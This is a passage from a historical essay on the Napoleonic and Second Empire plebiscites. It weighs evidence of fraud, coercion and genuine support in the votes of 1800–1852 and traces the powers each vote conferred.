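The shorter electoral rolls account for between a tenth and a little over a quarter of the rise in these towns. The rest came from men who changed their vote, stopped voting no or turned out for the first time, or from officials who altered the count. In Paris the roll shrank by 24 per cent, from 291,795 names to 221,793.

The rolls may have shrunk for innocent reasons. Officials compiled the 1851 lists in a hurry after the president restored the vote to the men who had lost it in 1850, so they probably contained many errors. In 1852 the government wanted to keep abstention down and told mayors to strike off the dead and the convicted. Some towns also removed soldiers, who voted separately, without always saying so. Bluche therefore draws no firm conclusion. Still, the order to remove convicted men may have taken the vote from some political opponents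 as well as ordinary criminals, and the totals do not separate the two.

### Did martial law produce the yes vote?

Bluche also used the index to compare departments in 1851 by whether they had seen a rising and whether they were under a state of siege.

| Departments | Adherence index, 1851 |
|---|---|
| Rising and state of siege | 57.2 |
| State of siege, no rising | 68.0 |
| Neither | 68.9 |
| Rising, no state of siege | 69.3 |

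Support for the yes vote was almost the same in quiet departments under martial law as in quiet departments without it, which suggests that martial law alone did not frighten large numbers of people into voting yes. Support was more than ten points lower in departments that had seen both a rising and martial law, so the army's presence did not wipe out the opposition there.

The comparison does not rule out coercion, because the government did not choose these departments at random. It sent troops to places it already distrusted, and some of those places might have scored well below 68 in a free vote. Fear could have raised the vote just enough to hide that. The comparison also measures only the extra effect of martial law. The departments without it had the same silent press, the same printed yes ballots and the same prefects, so nobody knows what the index would have been if people had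 voted freely.

Bluche considers the size of the yes vote suspect in some districts. Béziers, in the Hérault, had been a centre of revolt, yet its district had an index of 56.1, compared with 39.2 for the whole department. The district of Clamecy, a town that rebels had briefly held, reached 83.7. Bluche accepts that many left-wing voters did vote yes, and some rebels had even thought they were rising in support of Louis-Napoleon.

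In 1852 the Hérault's index rose from 39.2 to 66.7, and in its district of Saint-Pons from 34.9 to 80.8. It is hard to believe that so many people became Bonapartists in eleven months while the mixed commission was sending their neighbours to Algeria. But the economy had also improved, and a decree of March 1852 had pleased Protestants, who were numerous in parts of the south. In the strongly Protestant cantons of the Ardèche, Lozère and Gard the index rose from 20 to 65.3.

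### Stolen or inflated?

Victor Hugo argued that theft made the vote void, and after 1870 this view became close to official doctrine. In July 1881 the Third Republic granted pensions of up to 1,200 francs a year to victims of the coup. Devos (1992), in *La Troisième République et la mémoire du coup d'Etat de Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte*, shows that the republicans passed the law with the elections three weeks later in mind, when they wanted rural support. Their motives do not weaken the evidence about conditions in 1851, which historians who accept that the majority was real also describe. Anceau writes that the vote took place in terror.

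The case for wholesale fraud is much weaker. Bluche argues that large-scale fraud was almost inconceivable, because the new regime wanted to rest its authority on a genuine popular will. That is not very convincing by itself, since the first Napoleon's government wanted the same thing and still falsified the vote of 1800. Better evidence comes from the archives, where Bluche and a team of students went through the returns for 1851 and 1852 and reached totals close to the official ones. Bluche treats Corsica as a special case. His recount could show whether the ministry had changed the figures in Paris, but it was less likely to show whether a mayor had falsified his own.

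Several people who disliked the result thought the majority was genuine. They could not measure public opinion, but they had no reason to flatter Louis-Napoleon. George Sand, the republican novelist, wrote in May 1852 that there had been excessive terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. Karl Marx had hoped that voters would reject the coup, and when they approved it he blamed the peasants' illusions. Jules Ferry, later a leading politician of the Third Republic, called the peasants' vote free and sincere.

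The election of December 1848 gives a rough check on whether Louis-Napoleon would have won a free vote in 1851. He won about 5.4 million votes in 1848, against rival candidates and with an opposition press, and two million more in 1851. If all two million had really wanted to vote no, he would still have won by about 5.4 million to 2.6 million. Even if every man who abstained had also been an opponent, he would have been ahead by almost a million. The weak point is the assumption that his supporters of 1848 had stayed loyal, since many had voted for the left in 1849. But it seems unlikely that he would have lost a free vote, because some 3.4 million of his 7.4 million yes voters would have had to be secret opponents, or a smaller number together with most of the abstainers.

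The gap between town and country also suggests that the 1851 figures reflect real opinion, even if officials inflated them. The index for the Seine, which included Paris, was 25.5, the lowest in France, while the Aisne, in the north, reached 82.2. In the canton of Palluau, in the royalist Vendée, 82 per cent of voters stayed away. A government that was making up results would have been unlikely to report such a low score for the capital.

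The results of 1852 are less trustworthy. The yes vote rose by 34,000 in the Finistère and by 37,000 in the Ille-et-Vilaine, both in Brittany, and Bluche suspects that officials there either altered the figures or removed names from the electoral rolls. But the yes vote also fell in 32 departments and in the army. In the western canton of Cholet it dropped from 4,015 to 2,538, probably because royalists who had welcomed a coup against the Republic would not vote for a Bonaparte emperor. Men in such places could evidently still refuse to vote yes, at least by staying at home.

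The vote of 1870 suggests how much opposition the 1852 result may have hidden. By then republican newspapers were openly attacking the Empire and the coup that had created it. The yes vote fell by about half a million from 1852, to 7.35 million, while the no vote rose sixfold, to 1.54 million. Eighteen years had passed and the question was different, so some of this opposition was certainly new, but some had probably existed in 1852.

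## Why did so many people vote yes?

No single motive explains the yes votes. Peace probably did the most to raise the vote for the first Napoleon in 1802, while his nephew Louis-Napoleon gained most in 1851 from the family name and fear of the left. Louis-Napoleon also gave voters no clear alternative, so a man who disliked the coup could still vote yes because he feared what would happen if Louis-Napoleon lost.

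Few voters left a record of their reasons, so historians mostly have to test a motive indirectly, by checking whether the yes vote was strongest when and where that motive should have mattered most.

### Disorder, peace and the Church, 1800–1804

In 1797 the Directory annulled the elections in 49 departments and shut out 177 deputies. The next year it kept out another 121. Rabnett says people accepted a new regime partly because of this contempt for voters, the yearly elections, and the unfinished war against royalist rebels in the west. He quotes the deputy Pierre Cabanis, who complained that voting every year kept the country in a "fever state" for half the time or more, though Cabanis had supported the coup and had reason to justify it.

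Weariness with all this explains why so few people fought for the Directory much better than it explains why men voted for Bonaparte. The registers of 1800 opened within weeks of the Directory's fall, so they should have been full if weariness had driven men to sign. Only about 24 per cent of eligible men signed yes, and those who were sick of politics may have stayed at home.

Peace fits the changes in the vote better. Austria made peace in February 1801 and Britain in March 1802, and the order for the vote on the life consulate followed in May. The yes vote rose from about 1.55 million in the first vote to about 3.6 million. Britain and France went back to war in May 1803, and in 1804 the yes vote stopped growing. The new prefects had also begun to press for signatures between the first two votes, but they were still in their posts in 1804, so their efforts do not easily explain both the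 rise and the standstill, though pressure may have reached its limit by then. Rabnett thinks Bonaparte's reputation for bringing order and glory lasted long enough after the peace ended to help him in 1804, which would explain why the vote held steady.

Bonaparte signed the Concordat, a religious settlement with the Pope, in July 1801 and published it at Easter 1802, about three weeks before he ordered the vote. It restored public Catholic worship after a decade of conflict. The Pope also accepted that people who had bought confiscated Church land could keep it, so the settlement reassured the buyers as well as the faithful.

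The Concordat's effect on the vote is harder to see. Support stayed weakest in the west, although Catholics there should have been the most grateful, since attacks on the Church had helped to start the region's royalist revolt. In Languedoc, in the south, Bluche found no difference in voting between Catholic and Protestant areas in 1804. By 1815 there was a clear one, because many Protestants backed Napoleon's return while Catholics, who were mostly royalist, abstained. The Concordat seems to have calmed a quarrel and removed a reason for hostility for a few years, without creating many enthusiasts.

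### The name and the election of 1848

The best evidence that people wanted a Bonaparte comes from an election that Louis-Napoleon did not control. On 10 December 1848, French men chose a president by direct vote for the first time. Louis-Napoleon had spent years in exile and in prison and had little political experience. His main rival, General Cavaignac, headed the government and had put down a workers' rising in Paris that June. Louis-Napoleon won about 5.4 million votes, or 74.2 per cent, according to Université Paris Nanterre (2017), and Cavaignac won about 1.4 million.

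Louis-Napoleon's friend Victor de Persigny led the small group of supporters who ran the campaign, with money from Louis-Napoleon's fiancée and a cousin. They flooded the country with popular propaganda that linked Louis-Napoleon to the legend of his uncle, Napoleon. The legend had been growing since the 1820s, when readers bought Napoleon's recollections from his last exile on Saint Helena, in which he appeared as a friend of liberty whom other kings had forced into war.

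Voters saw different things in Louis-Napoleon's name. Rhoden (2023) recounts in *From dictator to democrat* that journalists variously presented him as a tool of the conservatives, a socialist dreamer, a fool, a demagogue and a defender of order. Rhoden describes the new president as "all things to all men", which was a great advantage now that virtually all men could vote. His voters in 1848 included both conservatives and people who leaned left.

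The 1848 presidential election shows that millions of men liked Louis-Napoleon when they had rivals to choose from and newspapers that attacked him. But they elected him for a single four-year term, and many of them voted for the left the next year, so the result does not show that they wanted him to rule alone.

The petitions of 1851 to let Louis-Napoleon stand again are a further sign that many people wanted him to stay. *France Speaks!* (2020) counts more than 1.6 million signatures, above the usual figure of nearly 1.5 million. Critics at the time said that the government had orchestrated the campaign, and officials certainly helped it along. But the article, based on the petitions themselves, concludes that they could not have succeeded without real popularity. Bluche adds that the map of the petitions looks much like the map of the yes vote that December. People signed months before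 the coup, so the areas that voted yes most heavily already favoured him before martial law.

George Sand thought voters were loyal to Louis-Napoleon because they had elected him. In a letter of May 1852 to the Italian revolutionary Giuseppe Mazzini, she wrote that it was sweet and flattering for a worker or a peasant to be able to say "It's me who makes the emperors now!" She thought the people had felt their strength in 1848 and would not contradict themselves so soon or scatter their votes among other candidates. She called these voters ignorant and short-sighted, but she predicted their approval of the Empire six months before it happened. Pride in an earlier choice would also explain yes votes in quiet villages where people had little to fear from the army or the left, but it explains less in the large towns, where many people turned against him.

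### Fear of the left

Under the constitution of 1848, elections for the Assembly and the presidency were both due in the spring of 1852. The democratic socialists, the main party of the left, hoped to win both, while conservatives expected anarchy and a new Terror. Sandoni (2017), in *Un coup d'État de Dieu*, a study of how French Catholics reacted to the coup, places their response within this "great fear of 1852". Bonapartists exploited this fear in their propaganda. In the spring of 1851 they handed out thousands of copies of Auguste Romieu's pamphlet *Le spectre rouge de 1852* ("The red spectre of 1852"). But the conservative and moderate press already believed in the danger, and the fear did not depend on propaganda.

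At first the coup did little to ease that fear. Louis-Napoleon had dissolved an Assembly with a conservative majority and given the vote back to men whom the conservatives had struck off. His troops had arrested deputies, including several Catholics. Then the risings began, and within days the government's newspapers, which had presented the coup as a strike against the Assembly on behalf of the people, were saying that the president was saving society from socialism. On 7 December a man in Boulogne-sur-Mer wrote to Louis Veuillot, editor of the Catholic newspaper *L'Univers*, that everyone there saw the coup as a bold inoculation with the "virus of 1852". On that reasoning the risings proved how great the danger had been, although the coup had set them off.

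Catholic leaders spread the argument. Charles de Montalembert, the best-known Catholic politician in France, had signed a protest against the dissolution of the Assembly. On 14 December *L'Univers* published a letter in which he told Catholics to vote yes because the choice was between revolution and order, though he said he was preaching neither absolute confidence nor unlimited devotion. Most bishops kept quiet until the risings, partly because they did not know whether the coup would succeed, and then encouraged a yes vote, usually in private. The bishop of Chartres did so openly, telling his clergy that Providence was offering no other means of salvation at that moment.

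Sandoni thinks that Montalembert and *L'Univers* brought Louis-Napoleon several hundred thousand votes from people who might otherwise have abstained. That is possible, but it can't be checked because the returns do not separate Catholic votes from others.

The committee that spoke in France for the Bourbon claimant, the count of Chambord, told his followers to abstain, but most Catholic royalists in the countryside voted yes, according to Sandoni. Some hoped that Louis-Napoleon would prepare the way for their king. The abbé de Ségur, an aristocratic priest, wrote that he was voting for "Nap." because Louis-Napoleon was "macadamising" the road for Henri V, the name Chambord would take as king. In the west, however, several bishops wanted to stay neutral, and abstention was very high.

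Bluche's figures partly fit this account. He grouped the departments by their politics and calculated each group's median adherence index, again using the lower of the 1851 and 1852 scores.

| Political leaning of the departments | Median adherence index |
|---|---|
| Conservative | 74.2 |
| No strong leaning | 69.8 |
| Left | 64.0 |
| Legitimist (loyal to the Bourbon claimant) | 46.2 |

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in the Côte-d'Or, in Burgundy, where the most conservative cantons had a median index of 86.6 and the left-wing ones only 48. People who had voted for order in 1849 voted for Louis-Napoleon two years later. But the legitimists detested the left as much as anyone, and their departments gave him the least support. Where people hoped for the return of their own king, fear of the left was often not enough to win their votes. Fear also doesn't explain most of the left's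 yes votes, and an index of 64 means there were a great many of them.

### The votes that came back

Louis-Napoleon gave the left an obvious reason to be grateful when he repealed the law of 31 May 1850 in the same decree that dissolved the Assembly. The law had struck nearly three million men off the electoral rolls, mainly by requiring three years' continuous residence and an entry on the tax roll. The decree appears in Taxile Delord's *Histoire illustrée du Second Empire* (1880–1883), a republican history fiercely hostile to the coup. Delord admits that the Assembly was very unpopular with the workers of Paris. He blames this on paid agents and Catholic societies, but workers already had good reason to resent an Assembly that had taken away their vote.

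Gratitude for the repeal should have been strongest in the cities, because the law had most affected workers who moved around to find jobs. Yet the Seine had the lowest index in 1851. Paris may be an unfair test, because soldiers had just fired on its boulevards, but support for Louis-Napoleon was also weak in other large towns. The repeal probably helped him in another way, by depriving republicans of their best argument. Anyone who called for resistance in the name of the Assembly was defending the body that had disfranchised three million people.

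Many on the left voted yes. In left-wing strongholds in the centre and south, they often supplied between a quarter and a third of the yes votes. In two cantons of the Yonne, Saint-Sauveur and Saint-Fargeau, Bluche estimates that at least 40 per cent of the men who had voted for the far left backed Louis-Napoleon in 1851, and at least 57 per cent in 1852. Some saw him as a protector against local landowners and notables. Others were surely frightened or wanted the repression to stop, but Bluche does not attribute all these votes to fear.

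### Did smallholding peasants make the Second Empire?

The most famous explanation of the yes vote is Marx's, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, written in the months after the coup. He argued that Louis-Napoleon represented the peasants who owned small plots of land, the largest class in France. The Revolution and the first Napoleon had secured them their plots. Each family worked its own land, produced most of what it needed and had little to do with the others, so the peasants were alike but unorganised, and Marx compared them to potatoes in a sack. They could not defend their common interests in their own name, and they looked for a master to protect them. Tradition taught them that a man named Napoleon would bring back the old glory. Marx limited his claim to conservative peasants who wanted to save their plots, and he knew that others had rebelled.

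Bluche compared the map of the yes vote with the map of small property and found no match, though Marx's explanation implies that the yes vote should have been strongest where smallholders were most common. In areas of small property, weak support for the yes was if anything more common than strong support. The main stronghold of the yes vote ran from the Pas-de-Calais to Lorraine, across some of the most literate countryside in France. The Oise and the Somme, two northern departments with few large towns but a fair number of industrial workers, had indexes of 80.8 and 80.7. Only about 3 per cent of French people worked in factories at the time, and many workers lived in villages. Depending on the region, rural yes voters might be day labourers, tenants, big farmers or artisans.

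Marx was right that the countryside carried the vote. Bluche's team sorted the communes of eastern France by number of registered voters and found that support fell steadily as communes got larger.

| Registered voters in the commune (eastern France) | Adherence index, 1851 | Adherence index, 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 60.5 | 69.3 |
| 1,500 to 4,000 | 44.7 | 60.4 |
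| Over 4,000 | 29.2 | 48.9 |

Part of this gap exists because voters in large towns were freer than villagers. A man in a large town could abstain unnoticed and could hear republican arguments by word of mouth, even with the newspapers closed, whereas in a village the mayor knew him. So the table probably overstates how much more the villages liked Louis-Napoleon, though most of them had favoured him before the coup.

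Peasants' votes also changed over time. According to an essay in Books and Ideas on the French left and its rural voters, they backed the conservatives in April 1848 and did much to elect Louis-Napoleon that December. In 1849 some rural areas swung to the democratic socialists. Republicans were baffled, and Victor Hugo's picture of ignorant peasants misled by talk of the "Reds" became their standard explanation for decades. That explanation doesn't easily account for the literate villages of the north-east.

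Bluche warns against inferring how individuals voted from maps like his, and a comparison in his book shows why. In parts of western France, people still called districts "Blue" if they were loyal to the Revolution and "White" if they were loyal to the king. South of the Loire, the Blue cantons had a median index of 65.5 and the White ones only 39.8, so Louis-Napoleon looks like the candidate of the Revolution's heirs. In the Sarthe, a little to the north, the White cantons had 78.6 and the Blue ones 68.5, so he looks like the candidate of the right. Combining the two areas puts the Blue cantons ahead, 66.7 to 49.9, and hides the reversal in the Sarthe.

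The same warning partly protects Marx's argument. In a department full of smallholdings with a weak yes vote, the smallholders might still have voted yes and the townspeople no. Only returns by occupation could settle this, and the ballots were anonymous. But Marx's argument would lead us to expect the yes vote to be strongest in the smallholding regions, and Bluche's maps show that it was not.

### What voters wrote on their ballots

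Some men wrote comments on their ballots, which bring us closer to individual voters than statistics can. Officials kept many of these ballots to justify rejecting them, and Huet studied the ones from Paris. The most common message was "Republic" or "Long live the Republic!" In 1851 a man with shaky spelling wrote "No" and added a cheer for the constitution. Others insulted Louis-Napoleon in terms they could not have safely used in public.

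Some Parisians objected to the question itself. One wrote, "By what right do you question me?" Another protested against the vote and declared that he upheld the constitution. Huet explains that, for these men, even a no would have recognised Louis-Napoleon's right to consult the people, which he had acquired by breaking his oath. They turned up but refused to answer. One voter announced that he didn't care about yes or no, and another submitted an advertisement for goat's milk.

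Some voters also wrote friendly comments on their ballots. One man wrote "Yes for louis napoleon Bonaparte", called him "my friend" and signed his name, although the ballot was supposed to be secret. Others wrote to him directly to give advice or ask for a favour. Huet thinks these ballots show a wish for a direct bond with the leader, with no deputies or procedures in between, which is what the Bonapartists meant by the appeal to the people. In the Hautes-Alpes, in the south-east, a man voted "Yes, and I ask God's pardon for having been a red". He then called his former comrades looters and murderers, as the government's newspapers were doing that month. He may have meant it, or he may have expected an official to read it.

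Malcolm Crook, writing for Oxford University Press, traces the habit of annotating ballots to the electoral assemblies, where men had discussed their choice before voting. After the assemblies ended in 1848, writing on the ballot kept a little of that discussion going. One voter near Dijon drew an old man carrying a yes vote for Louis-Napoleon.

The surviving ballots are unrepresentative because officials treated many ballots with friendly messages as valid yes votes and burned them after the count, but kept the hostile ones. The collection therefore contains many reasons for refusing and few for accepting, and it can't reliably be used to estimate how many people felt either way.

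### What would have happened after a no?

Montalembert had urged Catholics to vote yes because he thought the alternative was worse, without asking them to trust Louis-Napoleon. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal formalized this kind of reasoning in 1978, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They studied votes on public spending in which an official who wants a large budget, the agenda-setter, makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The reversion point is what voters expect to happen if they reject the offer.

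Suppose executive power runs from 0, where nobody governs, to 10, where one man does as he pleases, and each voter chooses the option closer to his preferred level. The median voter, with as many people wanting more power than he does as wanting less, prefers 4. If he expects a no vote to lead to 0, which is 4 points below his preference, he will accept any proposal up to 8, which is 4 points above it. If he expects a no vote to lead to 3, he will accept nothing above 5. When the expected result of a no vote (the reversion point) is below the voter's preference, the highest level he will accept is twice his preference minus the reversion point. If the reversion point is 4, the ruler can gain no power beyond that level.

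The model also shows how a landslide can occur without enthusiasm. If every voter wants a level of power between 3 and 5, the ruler proposes 5.5 and a no vote means 0, then even a voter who wants 3 is closer to 5.5 than to 0. Everyone votes yes, and the ruler gets more power than any of them wanted.

In November 1851, France still had an elected Assembly, a constitution and a date for the next election. That arrangement might score 3 for executive power. The coup ended it, and a voter who feared civil war could well have expected a no on 20 December to lead to something close to 0. On these figures, the most executive power he would accept rose from 5 to 8 because Louis-Napoleon had destroyed the alternative, and the level he preferred need not have changed.

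In the proclamation of 2 December, which Delord prints in full, Louis-Napoleon promised that if he failed to win a majority he would call a new Assembly and hand back his mandate to it. He told voters who wanted "a government without strength, monarchical or republican" to answer no. But the no side had no candidate or programme, and the men who might have led a new Assembly were in prison, in exile or in hiding. Anyone who voted no also had to trust that Louis-Napoleon, who had just dissolved one Assembly by force, would hand power to another.

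The median voter's calculation does not apply to a voter who disbelieved the promise, because he expected Louis-Napoleon to stay whatever the result. Such a voter might vote yes to be safe, abstain, or vote no in protest. He had good grounds for doubt, because in a proclamation to the army posted the same day, Louis-Napoleon reminded soldiers that passive obedience to the government's orders was their strict duty. Voters also disagreed about whether the reversion point, a new Assembly, was desirable. For a republican in the south it was the best thing that could happen, while for a landowner in Normandy it might have meant the revolution he had been dreading since the spring.

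In the other plebiscites a no had different consequences. Rabnett points out that in 1800 nobody could say whether Bonaparte and his partners would give power back to the directors if they lost, or what chaos might follow. The consequences were much clearer in 1802, when a no would have left Bonaparte as First Consul for the rest of his ten-year term, and the Senate had already voted him ten more. Voters had little to fear from refusing him a life term, so under the model they had much less reason to accept giving him more power than they wanted. The jump in signatures in 1802 is therefore better evidence of real gratitude than the yes vote of 1851, even though the registers were open and the prefects were at work.

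The votes of 1870 can't be placed on a single scale of support for one-man rule. Napoleon III asked voters to approve reforms that reduced his own power, so a no vote would in theory have left him with more. But the wording also presupposed that they accepted the Empire, so neither answer expressed the view of a republican who welcomed the reforms. One Parisian wrote on his ballot that the question was obscure and impossible to answer, and many others wrote "yes and no".

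## What powers did a yes vote hand over?

Voters often approved only part of what the ruler gained. In 1800 and 1815 they accepted a complete constitution, with every power in it, but the government had already put it into force. In 1802 and 1804 they answered a short question about Napoleon's term or his heirs, while the appointed Senate made the other constitutional changes. In 1851 they allowed Louis-Napoleon to write a constitution that they never voted on. In 1852 they voted on an open proposal for a hereditary empire, so that vote is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the plebiscites misled people.

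### 1800: a constitution already at work

Anderson (1904), in *The Constitutions and Other Select Documents Illustrative of the History of France*, translates all 95 articles of the constitution of December 1799. The constitution let the First Consul appoint and dismiss ministers, ambassadors, officers, local administrators and the Council of State, which drafted the laws. On most other matters, the Second and Third Consuls could advise him and record their opinions, after which "the decision of the First Consul suffices". He served for ten years and could be reappointed without limit. Only ministers could be tried for the government's acts.

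Only the government could propose laws. A Tribunate of 100 members debated each proposal, and then the 300 members of the Legislative Body voted on it by secret ballot without speaking. Neither assembly could amend a proposal.

A man who voted yes also gave up electing his deputies. Instead, the citizens of each district would choose a tenth of their number for a local list. Those men would choose a tenth of themselves for a departmental list, and a third round would produce a national list. About six million voters would yield some 6,000 names, from which the Senate would pick the members of both assemblies. The first lists were not due until the following year, and anyone who already held a post went onto them automatically.

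All this was in the published text, so in 1800 the question matched the powers well. But the consuls claimed a mandate from the French people before anyone knew how the vote had gone. On 17 January 1800, three weeks before the government announced the result, they allowed only 13 political newspapers to keep publishing in Paris because, they said, the government was "particularly charged by the French people" with their security.

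It is also unclear what a no vote would have changed. The decree that made Bonaparte a provisional consul in November 1799 had only adjourned the old legislature until 20 February 1800, and by then the new assemblies had been at work for weeks. Article 95 required the government to offer the constitution to the people, but no article covered a rejection.

### The pamphlet of November 1800

On 1 November 1800, less than nine months after Lucien Bonaparte announced his inflated total, an anonymous 16-page pamphlet appeared in Paris to test how the public would take to a Bonaparte dynasty. Officials all over France received copies. It compared Bonaparte with Julius Caesar, with Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England after the execution of Charles I, and with George Monck, the general who brought the English monarchy back. D'Onofrio (2022), in *A lifelong and hereditary power*, follows the notes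 of Pierre-Louis Roederer, who was close to the Bonaparte brothers and attributed most of the text to the poet Louis de Fontanes and the ending to Lucien.

Bonaparte came out ahead in all three comparisons. Cromwell had killed his king, Monck had been content with a secondary role, and Caesar had owed his power to the cheers of his soldiers. Bonaparte had the approval of three million citizens "voting individually and in secret". In fact, about half of those citizens had never voted, and the rest had signed open registers. The false total was already an argument for giving Bonaparte more power.

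In the last pages, Lucien wrote that the fate of thirty million people depended on one man's life, and that if he died without an heir, France would fall back under the assemblies, the generals or the Bourbons.

The pamphlet backfired. Joseph Fouché, the police minister, told the prefects to stop distributing it, Bonaparte had a thousand copies burned at a parade, and Lucien lost the interior ministry. According to Roederer, Bonaparte admitted suggesting the comparison as a reply to English slanders, but called the last two pages madness because nobody would accept heredity as a law. He also said the nation was not yet ripe for it, which suggests that he objected more to the timing than to the idea.

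D'Onofrio thinks the pamphlet was probably a trial balloon. Lucien claimed that his brother, Bonaparte, had read the manuscript and corrected it in four places, and Roederer believed this but could not prove it. It would also fit the evidence if Lucien had been impatient and gone further than Bonaparte wanted.

### How the Senate learned to rewrite the constitution

The Senate offered Bonaparte a less public way to gain power. Under Article 21 it could only uphold or annul acts that the government or the Tribunate referred to it. The constitution had no amendment procedure, and Velley (2019), in *Une constitution trop « vivante » ?*, describes how Bonaparte and the senators gradually invented one.

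They began after the bomb attack of December 1800. Royalists were responsible, but Bonaparte wanted to punish the Jacobins. Article 46 of the constitution let the government arrest suspected conspirators if it released them or put them on trial within ten days. The consuls instead ordered the deportation of about a hundred Jacobins without trial, and the Senate approved the order on 5 January 1801. The senators argued that the constitution was silent on the matter, although Article 46 addressed it, and that in such cases only they could express the people's will.

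In March 1802 they used the same argument to remove Bonaparte's opponents from the two assemblies. They had better grounds this time, because the constitution did not specify how to choose the fifth of the members who were due to be replaced.

A month later Bonaparte wanted to let most of the émigrés, the people who had fled the Revolution, come home. Article 93 of the constitution forbade this "in any case" and ruled out new exceptions, but the senators found that the measure agreed with the constitution's spirit. The amnesty was probably sensible, which must have made the method harder to attack. By the time of the vote on the life consulate, the Senate had overridden two articles of the constitution it was supposed to protect.

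### 1802: one question and 86 articles

The Senate offered Bonaparte ten more years in office. He replied that he would accept "if the wish of the people commands what your suffrage authorises", but his order for the vote asked, "Shall Napoleon Bonaparte be Consul for life?" According to Velley, the idea of bypassing the Senate came from Cambacérès, the Second Consul, who told the Council of State that the constitution had constrained the senators. It had constrained Bonaparte too, since it provided for only one popular vote, on its own acceptance.

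According to a well-known story, the draft order had a second question, whether Bonaparte could name his successor, and he struck it out. The usual source is the 1827 memoirs of Antoine-Clair Thibaudeau, a member of the Council of State. The order Anderson translates has only one question, which fits the story but does not confirm it, and Velley does not mention a second.

On 4 August 1802 the Senate gave Bonaparte the right to propose a successor. He could put forward up to three names in turn, and the senators had to accept the third. Alternatively, he could leave a name under seal until his death, but the senators could then reject it. He therefore received most of the power that the second question would have asked voters to grant. If the story is true, he had decided not to risk a vote on that question.

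The succession took up only a few of the act's 86 articles. Bonaparte also gained the right to grant pardons, to ratify treaties of peace and alliance without a vote in the assemblies, and to appoint some senators directly. The Senate could now dissolve both assemblies, suspend juries, suspend the constitution in whole departments, and annul court judgments that endangered the state. It could do so only when the government proposed it, so in practice Bonaparte largely controlled these powers. The Tribunate was to shrink from 100 members to 50.

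Velley rejects the argument that men who wanted Bonaparte for life implicitly accepted whatever he needed to govern, because most of the articles had nothing to do with the question put to voters. He is surely right, since a man could want Bonaparte in office for life and still want juries. The act also had no legal basis except itself, because it laid down the procedure for passing acts of its kind, and the senators had no power to pass such acts before then.

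Article 54 let the Senate settle "all which has not been provided for by the Constitution" and was necessary for its operation. This comes close to an open-ended mandate, meaning authority without a fixed list of permitted acts or a fixed end. The 3.6 million men who signed yes had not been asked whether they wanted to grant one.

### 1804 and 1815: the title first

In 1804 voters had even less say over what Napoleon gained. Of the 142 articles in the senatus-consulte of 18 May, the first two created the office of emperor and gave it to Napoleon unconditionally. The last put a single proposal to the people, that the title should be hereditary in his family. The introduction to an English translation, *Constitution of the Year XII*, describes this as a vote on establishing the imperial dignity. Velley says that it concerned heredity alone, and the text supports him. If the noes had won, Napoleon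 would still have been emperor, but without a legal heir.

Under the new rules the title passed from eldest son to eldest son, and women could not inherit it. Napoleon, who had no children, could adopt a son or grandson of one of his brothers. After his own line came his brother Joseph's and then his brother Louis's. Lucien, who had argued for heredity in 1800, was not in the order of succession. Voters would have a say in choosing an emperor only if all these lines died out. In that case the Senate would propose a new emperor for them to accept.

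Napoleon also gained the right to appoint any citizen to the Senate, even beyond the old limit of 120 members. This let him fill the body that amended the constitution with his own men.

In October 1812 General Malet showed how little the 1804 vote on heredity had settled. He forged a senatus-consulte announcing that Napoleon had died outside Moscow and that the Empire was over, and used it to have the minister of police and the prefect of police locked up before he was caught. Velley points out that during the few hours when people believed the news, nobody thought of Napoleon's infant son or the succession rules of 1804. Officials were used to the Senate changing the regime and evidently found it plausible that it had done so again.

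In 1815 Napoleon returned to the method of 1800 by putting a whole text, the Additional Act, to the voters. He again applied it before he knew the result, but this time he apologised in a decree of 30 April, saying that he would have liked to wait for the people's acceptance but circumstances had forced him to act. Anyone who voted yes also accepted Article 67, which declared that the people gave nobody the right to propose restoring the Bourbons, even if Napoleon's dynasty died out.

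### 1851: five promises and a constitution

In December 1851, voters answered a single question on whether to keep Louis-Napoleon in authority and delegate to him the powers he needed to establish a constitution on the "bases" set out in his proclamation of 2 December. The five bases were each a line or two long. He issued the finished 58-article constitution on 14 January 1852 and never put it to a vote.

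| Basis in the proclamation | What the constitution of January 1852 provided |
|---|---|
| A responsible head of state, appointed for ten years | Louis-Napoleon governed for ten years. He answered only to the people, and only he could call a vote. He commanded the armed forces, declared war and made treaties. |
| Ministers who depended on the executive alone | He appointed and dismissed them, and only the Senate could bring charges against them. |
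| A Council of State to prepare the laws and defend them in debate | He appointed and dismissed its members. |
| A Legislative Body, elected by universal suffrage, to discuss and vote on laws | Only he could propose laws. Amendments needed the approval of the Council of State. He could dissolve the chamber, which normally sat for three months a year. |
| A second assembly of distinguished men to guard the constitution and public liberties | He appointed most senators, for life. They met in private and, with his approval, could fill gaps in the constitution by senatus-consulte. |

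The constitution included all five bases, so Louis-Napoleon kept to the letter of what voters had delegated. But the bases were so brief that the extent of his power depended on the details. The clearest example is the word "responsible", which a voter might reasonably have taken to mean that somebody could call the head of state to account. Under the constitution, he could choose when to consult the people and what to ask them.

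Some articles of the constitution had no connection with the five bases. Article 17 let Louis-Napoleon leave a sealed recommendation of a successor, much as his uncle could from 1802, although the people would elect the next president. Article 58 gave the force of law to every decree he issued between the coup and the first meeting of the new assemblies, at the end of March 1852. In those months he confiscated property from the Orléans family, the last royal house to reign, and brought in a harsh new press law.

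### 1852: an emperor by consent

Article 32 of the 1852 constitution required a popular vote for any change to its five bases, a safeguard that Napoleon I's constitution had lacked. The ten-year term was one of the five, so the Senate could not make Louis-Napoleon a hereditary emperor by itself. It passed the senatus-consulte of 7 November with one vote against, and the people voted two weeks later. He took the title only after that vote, whereas earlier plebiscites had usually followed the change they approved.

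Voters gave a single yes or no to a question with three parts. A yes vote approved restoring the imperial title for Louis-Napoleon, making it hereditary among his direct descendants, by birth or adoption, and giving him the right to settle the order of succession in the rest of the family. That last right mattered because he was unmarried and had no legitimate children. On 18 December he used it to put his uncle Jérôme and Jérôme's descendants next in line.

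A week later the Senate changed the constitution again, without a plebiscite. The emperor could now alter customs duties by signing a trade treaty, and order large public works by decree. The Legislative Body had to vote each ministry's budget as a single sum, so it could not reject one item without rejecting the whole budget. In 1860 Napoleon III used the treaty power to cut tariffs in an agreement with Britain. One of the five bases was the right of an elected chamber to vote on laws, and taking customs duties and most budget decisions away from the chamber seems to have changed that basis.

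### Why each step made the next one easier

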